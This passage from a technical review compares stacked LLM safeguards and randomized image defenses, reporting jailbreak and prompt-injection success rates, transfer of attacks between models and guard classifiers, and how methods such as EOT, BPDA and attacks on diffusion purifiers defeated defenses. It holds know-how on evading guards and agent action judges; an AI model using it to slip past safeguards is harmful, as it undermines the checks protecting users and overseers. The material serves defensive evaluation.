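The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, one wording of a request might pass only the likelihood filter, and another only the guard. The request could then get past either safeguard used alone, even if no single prompt could pass both.

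The table shows the results on Vicuna for each safeguard alone. In the second attack, discussed below, an LLM rewrites its own prompts. The last column uses 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal reminder | 75% | 7% | 39% |
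| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturb and vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the genetic search, the guard provided nearly all the protection. The perturb-and-vote wrapper helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Some of them work against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with a GCG-style suffix but none of the fluent ones. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the prompts the search had optimized against it.

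### Why a correlation of 0.6 proves so little

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests the attack succeeded on against each safeguard. Excluding the guard, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated runs of the same search against Vicuna with no safeguard correlated about as strongly, averaging 0.62 across three comparisons that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so the correlations between safeguards are not strong evidence of shared blind spots. Only five pairs of safeguards were above 0.62, by at most 0.03, which is far too small a difference for the experiment to resolve.

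Most of this agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The conclusion also held when a human's labels replaced the LLM grader's on the 584 results that the human had reviewed, with no pair above the undefended baseline.

This doesn't show that the safeguards share a mechanism, because the same correlation appears with no safeguard present, or that they are independent, since 0.6 is far from 0. The experiment could hardly have settled the question for most of the pairs. A safeguard that never blocks anything amounts to another run of the attack on the unprotected model, so two such safeguards should correlate at about 0.62 however different they are. The guard failed so rarely that its correlations with the other safeguards,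 0.01 to 0.11, are little evidence either way.

The second question ran into the same difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the searches against each safeguard and the unprotected model, and tried every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they have identical blind spots. But neither had blocked a single prompt, so both simply passed along Vicuna's own responses. The guard, by contrast, blocked 786 of the 800. (These figures come from only one of the three runs.)

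The same problem affects evaluations of a single guard, because the system's refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals the guard caused. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two guards placed in front of the same model, under an attack that presents harmful requests as images. The system refused all 100 requests with the first guard and 91 with the second. The first guard caused 99 of the 100 refusals. The second caused none, as the model would have refused those 91 requests without it.

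### Attacking the whole stack

The genetic search succeeded on 2% of the requests against all seven safeguards at once and on 3% against the guard alone. The experiment can't distinguish these figures, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six safeguards together. The search then succeeded on 57% of the requests, compared with 65% against the best of the six on its own, so stacking did help. But only 47% of the requests had gotten past all six when each was attacked separately, so stacking lowered the success rate by less than half as much as expected from the separate attacks.

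They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance in the searches is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. A search sometimes misses a prompt that it could have found, and because the prediction requires six searches to succeed, every such miss lowers the predicted success rate of the attack. By the formula, two runs against unprotected Vicuna, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only 67% of the requests, about 7 points below the rate for one run. The gap was about the same for the likelihood and anomaly filters, which together allowed 72% against a predicted 65%, although they blocked almost nothing. Whatever the cause, results from separate attacks made the stack look safer than it was.

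The harm to ordinary users was much larger than the benefit. Under a veto, one false alarm is enough to cause a refusal. The full stack refused 83% of the matched harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard alone and 8% for Vicuna without safeguards. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of these requests were refused by at least one of them. The stack refused another 23% that no safeguard had refused alone. The layers clearly did interact here, because the refusal reminder and the perturb-and-vote wrapper both change what the model sees and how it responds. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the stack refused 398 of 400.

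The safeguards ranked differently under the rewriting attack, which works much like PAIR. It tried about 24 prompts per request, while the genetic search tried about 720, and it was weaker against every safeguard except the guard. It got past the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search. The genetic search can only rearrange sentences around the harmful request, which the guard usually recognizes, whereas an LLM can reword the request itself until it looks harmless.

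Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard hardly reduced this attack's success. This comparison probably understates the guard's effect a little, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts found without one. The best safeguard against the rewriting attack was the refusal reminder, which had done nothing against the genetic search. The full stack's 2% is therefore a result for one attack, and is weak evidence of what a different attacker could achieve.

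### What the old models can't tell us

Vicuna is useful for this kind of experiment because it fails often. On Llama 2 without safeguards, the genetic search succeeded on only 15% of requests, and agreement between its runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. This baseline is too unstable for comparisons between safeguards to mean much. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts on Llama 2, but it also refused every harmless request in both test sets. Llama 2 alone refused half of the matched harmless requests. Without the guard, the stack allowed 6.3% of attempts, no better than the 5.3% allowed by the refusal reminder alone.

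The problem is likely to be worse with the strongest current models, because when attacks rarely succeed, it takes many attempts to learn whether two safeguards fail on the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

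The exact numbers from Vicuna should therefore not be applied to current systems. The warnings about method apply more widely, because a filter that never triggers will produce a misleading correlation whichever model it is used with.

### Newer models and different kinds of check

Better evidence on newer models comes from a different task, deciding whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four LLM judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and a layer of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The test included 560 actions that the system should block.

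Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%. Putting these figures into the formula gives ρ = 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4% on its own, but it and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, about what independence would predict. Adding a judge from another company did not provide the same independence. The errors of the DeepSeek judge that Yang added were correlated with those of the other judges about as strongly as the Anthropic judges' errors were with one another.

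Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

The result for rules and judges is encouraging but limited. The standard rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and similar infrastructure, so they added little there even if they failed independently of the judges. On a set of risky commands from another team, the rules and judges tended to fail together. Most importantly, nobody was trying to evade the system. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

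Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of safeguards, again with attacks that were not designed for the defenses. Llama Guard, checking the model's outputs, removed 67% of the successful attacks on average, and WildGuard removed 71%. Together they removed 84%, whereas they would have removed roughly 90% if they had failed independently. Four output guards removed 88%, so the later guards added little.

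Luo and Han's results also show that stacking safeguards need not cause massive over-refusal. On GPT-5.4-mini, a combination of five guards and a step that modifies the prompt stopped all the attacks that had worked without it, and refused 7.6% of 250 harmless requests. A pair of input filters reduced attack success by 90% and refused only 1.2%. The 83% in the Vicuna experiment reflects that particular set of safeguards, and perhaps also harder test requests. But they chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models, so the reductions are best read as results against a static attacker.

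### Attacks that transfer between LLMs

A defender might instead use different LLMs for the same task, so that an attack on one fails on the others. How well this works depends heavily on which model the attack came from.

The largest test is a public competition in indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. They then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

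Attacks often failed even when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model where they had first succeeded, so a transfer rate of 44% to 81% is high. Some of this transfer may reflect participants reusing ideas across models. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The image detectors showed the same one-way pattern.

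Weak models can still help an attacker who can try repeatedly. The attacks in *CoFiBreak* (2026) came from a system trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On Claude Opus 4.6, they succeeded on 13.2% of requests with one attempt and on 52.8% with ten. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 45.3% and 89.9%. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 13.2% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 76% of the time. The actual rate of 52.8% suggests that attempts on the same request tend to fail together, which helps the defender here.

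How well an attack transfers between models also depends on its type. GCG-style gibberish strings seem to depend heavily on the model family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings optimized separately for each task on Qwen3-4B worked 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks in *JailBound* (2026), optimized on another Qwen model, transferred to other families more easily, succeeding 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

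Other evidence suggests that transfer between models can be rare. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether people can talk an AI agent into making a payment it should not make. Of 2,809 attacks replayed on 14 models, 83 beat at least one model, 43 of those beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. These counts exclude the easiest level, where the agent's instructions told it to comply and some attacks beat 13 of the 14 models. Switching models would probably stop a known attack in this setting, but it would not stop somebody from finding a new one.

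An attacker may also be able to make jailbreaks transfer better. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that jailbreaks transfer better when they are strong on the source model and when the source and target models represent prompts similarly. When they trained the source model on the target's responses to harmless prompts, attacks on the source transferred better. Attackers may therefore be able to build a useful copy of a secret model from its answers to ordinary questions.

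### Attacks that transfer between guards

Guard models sometimes share very few vulnerabilities. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes attacks that change an image slightly so that a guard flags a safe input as unsafe. They worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they targeted, but at most 3.7% of the time on the other guards. The paper attributes this difference to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. The attacks transferred considerably less than attacks did between most of the image classifiers in the previous section.

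Safeguards can also miss attacks written in ordinary language. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors from two companies. All three missed injected instructions that changed the model's behavior but didn't look harmful, such as an instruction to translate the output. On the attacks they missed, the detectors were on average at least 99% confident that the input was safe, so lowering the alarm threshold a little would not have helped. An LLM used as a judge missed the same kind of attack.

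In this case there is evidence of a shared cause. Biswas varied the wording of the instruction separately from whether it appeared inside a document, and found that the detectors responded mainly to harmful wording rather than to the instruction's placement. A second detector that also relies on harmful wording won't help much against an attacker who avoids it.

Guards can also share a weakness with the model they protect. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts developed against Llama 3.1 8B got past four guard classifiers about 82% of the time on average. Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and all ten did substantially worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, the best overall, fell from 91% to 34%. Young suspects that the guards had seen benchmark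 prompts in training. If so, benchmarks would make a stack of guards look much safer than it is.

Low transfer rates can also mislead. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that altered text from one collection of toxic comments fooled Llama Guard 2 only 2% to 3% of the time. But this rate covers only texts that the guard had judged correctly before they were altered, and the guard had recognized only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in that collection. On hate speech, which the guard was trained to detect, 31% to 42% of the attacks transferred.

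### Which lessons survive the move to LLMs

Joint attacks are useful for testing LLM safeguards as well as image defenses. Developers can't estimate a stack's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its separate safeguards, and even relying on the overlap between separate attacks can make the stack look too safe. So far, though, attackers haven't had the near-certain success against LLM safeguards that they had against image defenses. Joint searches beat the combined image detectors on every image, but the genetic search beat the full stack around Vicuna on only 2% of requests. That figure is not very reassuring, because an attack requiring far fewer resources got past the stack's main component six times as often.

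Attacks also transfer between LLMs, but less reliably than between image classifiers and more in one direction. Attacks that work on the most robust LLMs usually work on weaker ones, and LLM judges tend to miss the same things even when they come from different companies. But optimized strings and image changes often fail outside the model family they were built for, so adding a model from another family can stop some of these attacks. It doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for an input that beats both models, as the DVERGE ensembles showed in vision.

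Adding more samples from the same model probably helps a defender least, and adding another LLM judge is only somewhat better. The best evidence is for adding a check that works in a different way, such as fixed rules on what an agent may do, but nobody tried to get around the rules in those tests.

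## How random and transformed inputs were defeated in vision

The members of an ensemble stay the same, so an attacker can search against them for as long as necessary. Randomly shifting, rescaling or redrawing an image before classifying it seemed to remove this advantage, because the attacker can't know in advance which version the network will receive.

### The defenses

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position and padded it with zeros to 331 pixels. This makes 12,528 possible versions of each image. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense came second out of 107 in a 2017 competition.

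Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

- cropping, which averages the predictions for 30 random crops of the image;
- color reduction, to 3 bits per color;
- JPEG compression;
- total variance minimization, which keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that fits them;
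- quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs, picking at random among the ten closest matches for each spot.

They had most faith in the last two, which are random and also have no usable gradient.

Dhillon and colleagues put the randomness inside the network. Their method, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some neurons in each layer on every run, with probabilities that depend on how active each neuron is, and scales up the outputs of the rest.

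*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) presents BaRT, the most elaborate of these defenses. BaRT picks several transformations from a large pool and applies them in random order with random settings. The pool includes compression, swirling, noise, zooming and color changes, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). Raff and colleagues hoped that many weak defenses would add up to a strong one, and reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work.

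### Why attacks on a single draw failed

In Xie and colleagues' test, the attacker knew about the random resizing and padding but optimized against one fixed version of it, with the image in the center. Two iterative attacks fooled the network on at least 98% of images in that version. When the defense then resized and padded the same attacked images at random, the network labeled 97% to 99% of them correctly.

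The random choice among 12,528 versions probably contributed little to this result. In another of their experiments, they attacked images at a width of 330 pixels and then enlarged them to 331, with no randomness. One network's accuracy under the stronger iterative attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. Both iterative attacks search for the smallest change that works, so they stop when the image is barely on the wrong side of the boundary, and almost any adjustment that the attacker didn't plan for pushes it back.

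Xie and colleagues also attacked 21 fixed versions at once, which reduced accuracy to 62.9% with an iterative method and 32.8% with a large single step. They called attacking all possible versions "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge.

The other early tests were weaker. Guo and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the network's parameters but didn't know about the defense. Dhillon and colleagues took a single step along a gradient computed from one random draw, so the step may have suited only the neurons active in that draw.

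### Averaging over the random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) changes the attacker's objective. Instead of looking for an image that fools the network under one transformation t, the attacker maximizes the average loss over all the transformations that the defense might draw:

maximize E[L(θ, t(x + δ), y)] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker knows the distribution of t but not the draw that the defense will make. They usually can't compute the average exactly, but they can estimate its gradient, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, they draw K transformations and compute

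g = (1/K) Σ ∇L(θ, ti(x + δ), y)

This estimate is right on average. If the gradient from one draw has variance σ², the sum of K independent gradients has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. The typical error is therefore σ/√K, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack depends on how often the estimated sign is right. If a pixel's average gradient is a tenth as large as its standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 30 draws raises this to 71%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

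The attacker should draw new random versions of the image at every step. The attack by Xie and colleagues reused the same 21 versions, so it found changes that suited those 21 but could fail on others.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, originally developed EOT to make adversarial examples that survive changes in viewpoint and lighting. They optimized 1,000 images over random rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of the randomly transformed versions of an image. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the network labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

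### Gradients through steps that have none

EOT needs a gradient for each transformation, but some transformations don't have a useful one. Rounding a color value, for instance, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives the attacker no direction for changing the image.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by replacing the transformation with a smooth approximation when working back from the loss to the pixels (the backward pass). The attacker still runs the real transformation when computing the network's output (the forward pass).

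The simplest stand-in is no transformation at all. A defense that compresses or cleans an image returns something close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can use

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

BPDA computes the gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the untransformed one. The direction is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. When He et al. attacked feature squeezing, they left the color-reduced image out of their search because they had no gradient for it. BPDA provides an approximate one.

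In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that attackers should use the stand-in only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass too worked far less well or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different defense.

### What fell in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from one major conference. Seven appeared strong because they masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

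"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked the input transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues. It used expectation over transformation (EOT) against cropping, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against compression and bit-depth reduction, and both against total variance minimization and quilting. The attack reduced accuracy under the strongest defense to 0%, and the model gave every image the label the attacker chose.

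Attacks also reduced accuracy to 0% against random resizing and padding, at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). An attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws. Against activation pruning, an attack that averaged over ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator; the attack worked 45% of the time. Adversarial training, which uses neither randomness nor transformations, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not improve on its developers' own attack.

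### Most of the defenses were barely random

After 2018, EOT became the standard way to attack a random defense. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether it had been necessary. They reran earlier attacks with K = 1, so that each step used the gradient from one fresh draw, and adjusted the number and size of the steps:

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
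|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The attack that Xie and colleagues had thought computationally impossible took 200 gradients per image. Attacks without EOT also broke two later random defenses, with success rates of 96.1% and 98.4%, but they took 4,000 and 40,000 steps.

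Ordinary PGD works here because it takes many steps, which together average over the random draws even though each step uses only one. In the example above, each single-draw step moves the pixel in the right direction 54% of the time. After 1,000 small steps, the right moves outnumber the wrong ones by about 80 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. Xie and colleagues missed this effect because their attacker reused the same version or versions at every step.

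EOT does help once there is enough randomness. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images, as in randomized smoothing (a defense that can come with a proof of robustness). The noise had a standard deviation of half the full pixel range, and each attack could compute 1,000 gradients. Attacks that used 100 steps with ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for attacks that used 1,000 steps with one draw per step.

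### BaRT took longer

BaRT has much more randomness than the earlier defenses, and Raff and colleagues had tested it with both EOT and BPDA. It survived for about three years. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt it for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with ε = 16/255. They kept everything in the attack the same except the source of the gradients:

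| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Small network trained to imitate each one (the original test) | 52.3% |
| No transformation at all | 36.5% |
| Exact gradient where one exists | 25.2% |

BPDA worked less well with the trained stand-ins than when it treated every transformation as leaving the image unchanged. One reason is that each output pixel of the small network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, in an image 224 pixels wide, so the network could not imitate a crop. It was also trained only on untouched images, but during an attack it received images that other transformations had already altered. BPDA depends on the quality of its stand-in, so a poor one can make a weak defense look strong.

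Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this type they could. They used 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and tuned the settings for robustness. Standard EOT lowered its accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, but a better attack lowered it to 6.3%.

The better attack still averages over random draws, but it reduces the noise in the gradient and copes better with what remains. It averages the network's raw scores before computing the loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct one. It gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the network's shortcut connections, which varies less from draw to draw. It also uses momentum, so each step depends partly on the directions of earlier ones. Without momentum, the attack lowered accuracy only to 51%, while standard EOT with momentum lowered it to 23%.

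AutoAttack, an off-the-shelf set of attacks, did worst, leaving the defense with 85.5% accuracy. Its component attacks usually stop as soon as the network makes a mistake. Against a random defense, that mistake may be due to one random draw, and the network may well classify the same input correctly on the next.

The result was less clear-cut on CIFAR-10, where the tuned defense kept 29.9% accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. But two versions of adversarial training kept 45% and 47% without randomness, and adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy only to 41.3%.

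### Robustness against invariance

Adding still more randomness doesn't solve the problem, because the network has to classify the transformed images correctly. An ordinary network gets worse as the transformations get stronger, so defenders train it on transformed images until its answers no longer depend on the random draw. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every transformation t

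If this equation held exactly, the network would give the same answer with or without the transformation, even for attacked images. The defense would then do nothing, and an attacker could ignore the transformation and attack the network directly.

Gao and colleagues prove that the trade-off exists in a simple case, which can be followed with numbers. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier goes by the sign of x. The attacker can move x by ε toward the wrong side. The argument has four steps:

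1. Without a defense, the classifier is right with probability Φ(1), and still right under attack with probability Φ(1 − ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. The defender adds random noise with a mean of 1 and variance σ². This shifts all the inputs to the right, but the classifier still puts its boundary at 0, so it makes more mistakes.
3. The defender retrains the classifier on noisy inputs. The boundary moves to 1, the new midpoint, and some of the accuracy returns.
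4. The defender takes a majority vote over many noisy runs. The noise cancels out, and the decision again depends only on the sign of x.

With ε = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Step | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| 2. Noise | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| 3. Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
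| 4. Noise, retraining and vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the measure in the last column, by which noise helps at first but the benefit disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy. The second-to-last column shows that the noisy classifier in this example gets fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended one. It looks more robust in the last column only because it has fewer right answers to lose.

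The same pattern appeared in real networks. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette photographs. Training on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images to more than 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With high levels of Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never worked on a network that hadn't been trained on noisy images, but they worked far more often after such training.

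The proof covers only the simple case, and the experiments don't rule out every random defense. A defense could avoid the trade-off if its random choices affected attacked images but not ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one direction for future work, and it is roughly what purification is meant to do.

### Diffusion purification

A purifier tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. The leading purifiers use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) describe how the defender first adds random noise to the image, enough to mask the attacker's small changes but not so much that the content of the picture is lost. The diffusion model then removes the noise.

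In early tests, DiffPure, the best-known of these purifiers, did better than many adversarially trained networks. But a purifier's gradient runs through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results often takes more memory than is available. DiffPure's evaluation therefore used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recomputing those results with a numerical solver, but errors in the solver make the gradient inaccurate. Other evaluations used BPDA, which only approximates the gradient.

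Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through the purifier, and used fewer and larger denoising steps when memory ran out. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with EOT, the accuracies were:

| Purifier | Earlier source of gradients | Accuracy | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |

DiffPure's corrected figure is about the same as the 47% that adversarial training had kept in 2018, although the networks were different.

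Measured accuracy also depended on the choice of attack. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy instead of 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) suggests that randomness interferes with how AutoAttack adjusts its step size. The choice of attack can even reverse the ranking of defenses. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that purification does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EOT. Since robust accuracy should come from the strongest attack available, a comparison based on AutoAttack alone favors purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges this problem but still uses AutoAttack to compare a new purifier with adversarial training.

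Later attacks went beyond plain averaging. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all the random purifications can produce a poor gradient. If a brighter pixel helps fool some purifications and a darker one helps fool others, the average may be close to zero and help with neither. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool and takes effect within 10 to 30 steps.

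In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) challenged the central idea of purification, that a diffusion model returns an attacked image to the range of natural ones. They proved that gradient attacks effectively target the diffusion model itself, so the purifier starts to produce adversarial images. They attribute earlier optimism about purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each attacked image only once, although a real attacker can resubmit it.

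Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes broad, smooth changes instead of fine-grained ones. The denoiser tends to leave these changes in because they look more like natural variation. *TARO* (2026) found that this attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy. The result isn't directly comparable with DiffPure's 46.8% because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes.

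In the same tests, two newer purifiers, including the one proposed in *TARO*, were substantially more robust. This result justifies studying purification further but is hardly enough to trust it yet. The direct attack required so much computation that it covered only 64 images in each of three trials, and its strategy predates these purifiers.

Other work from 2026 shows that evaluation is still unsettled. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) lists memory limits and unstable results caused by randomness as continuing obstacles. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes randomness and gives the attacker full knowledge of the purifier, but it approximates the gradients with BPDA, the method that had made GDMP look three times as robust as it was.

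*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for the web pages that AI agents read, using a much better attack that computes exact gradients and averages over noise. But on 20 pages, running this attack for longer and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. On ten pages, the paper's two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 128/255. A change that large can turn the whole page a uniform gray, so either the agent often guesses right or the attack missed changes that would have worked.

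### Where randomness did make attacks harder

Randomness often increases the computation an attack needs. PGD gets close to its best result on an ordinary network in about ten steps, whereas the attack of Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 before it leveled off. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) limited an attacker who knew the defense to a single step. That step broke fixed transformations completely, while random ones kept up to 23.8% accuracy. With no limit on steps, their accuracy fell to 0%.

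Diffusion purifiers take the most compute to attack. In *Keep It Real* (2025), attacking 64 images took two days on two A100 GPUs, or an hour and a half of GPU time per image, even though the purifier was a weak one with only nine denoising steps. The attack lowered the purifier's estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner don't count the extra computation an attack needs as robustness. They write that a defense is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. This is the right standard for judging whether adversarial examples exist, and computing also tends to get cheaper. The standard is less convincing when an attacker must pay for each attempt and has little to gain.

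The attacker may also have to change the image more. Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial example generally needs a larger change to survive a wider range of transformations. For example, it needs a smaller change to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Forcing a larger change is a more lasting benefit than forcing the attacker to use more computation, since extra computation doesn't remove a limit on visible changes.

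Gao and colleagues see the clearest practical benefit of random transformations against attackers who know little about them and can send only a few queries. Such an attacker can't easily tell whether a change to the image helped or the defense drew a different transformation. With enough queries, the attacker may be able to work out the transformations and average over them on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the range of possible transformations.

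## Randomized LLM defenses under adaptive and repeated attack

SmoothLLM exploits the fragility of the gibberish strings that GCG produces. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small share of a string's characters usually stops it from working, much as enlarging an attacked image by one pixel often led a classifier to label it correctly again. Ordinary requests tend to still work with a few typos, so adding typos to every prompt should make the attack fail while honest users still get their answers.

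### SmoothLLM step by step

The defense handles each prompt as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random. A "swap" replaces characters scattered through the text, an "insertion" adds new ones, and a "patch" replaces one unbroken stretch.
3. Run the LLM on every copy.
4. Have a judge label each response 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
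5. Compare the share of jailbroken responses with a threshold γ, normally one half.
6. If the share is above γ, return one of the jailbroken responses at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

The defender applies the changes across the whole prompt because they don't know where an attack string might be, or whether there is one. The rule in Step 6 comes from randomized smoothing, in which a classifier returns the label it gives most often to noisy copies of an image. The rule looks strange here, since a system with a reliable judge could instead withhold every response the judge flags.

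In the GCG tests, the judge checked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any response without one as a jailbreak. When q was large, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and this was also counted as a jailbreak. Some of the attack success rates are therefore too high.

GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against an unprotected Vicuna with 13 billion parameters, and on about half against Llama 2. With two copies of each prompt and 10% of characters swapped, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. When N is 2, the attack succeeds only if both responses are jailbreaks, so we can use the Vicuna result to estimate how often a single altered copy worked. If every prompt had the same chance p, then p² = 0.139 and p = 0.37, which means the swaps alone cut GCG's success rate from 98% to about 37%, and the vote cut it further to 13.9%. If some prompts withstood the swaps better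 than others, the average chance for a single copy was below 37%, but at least 13.9%.

With swaps and more than six copies, Robey and colleagues report success rates below 1%. Their headline comparisons use whichever N and q did best in a sweep, though, and a real defender can't choose the settings after seeing the attack. They also ran a comparison with N fixed at 10 and q at 5%:

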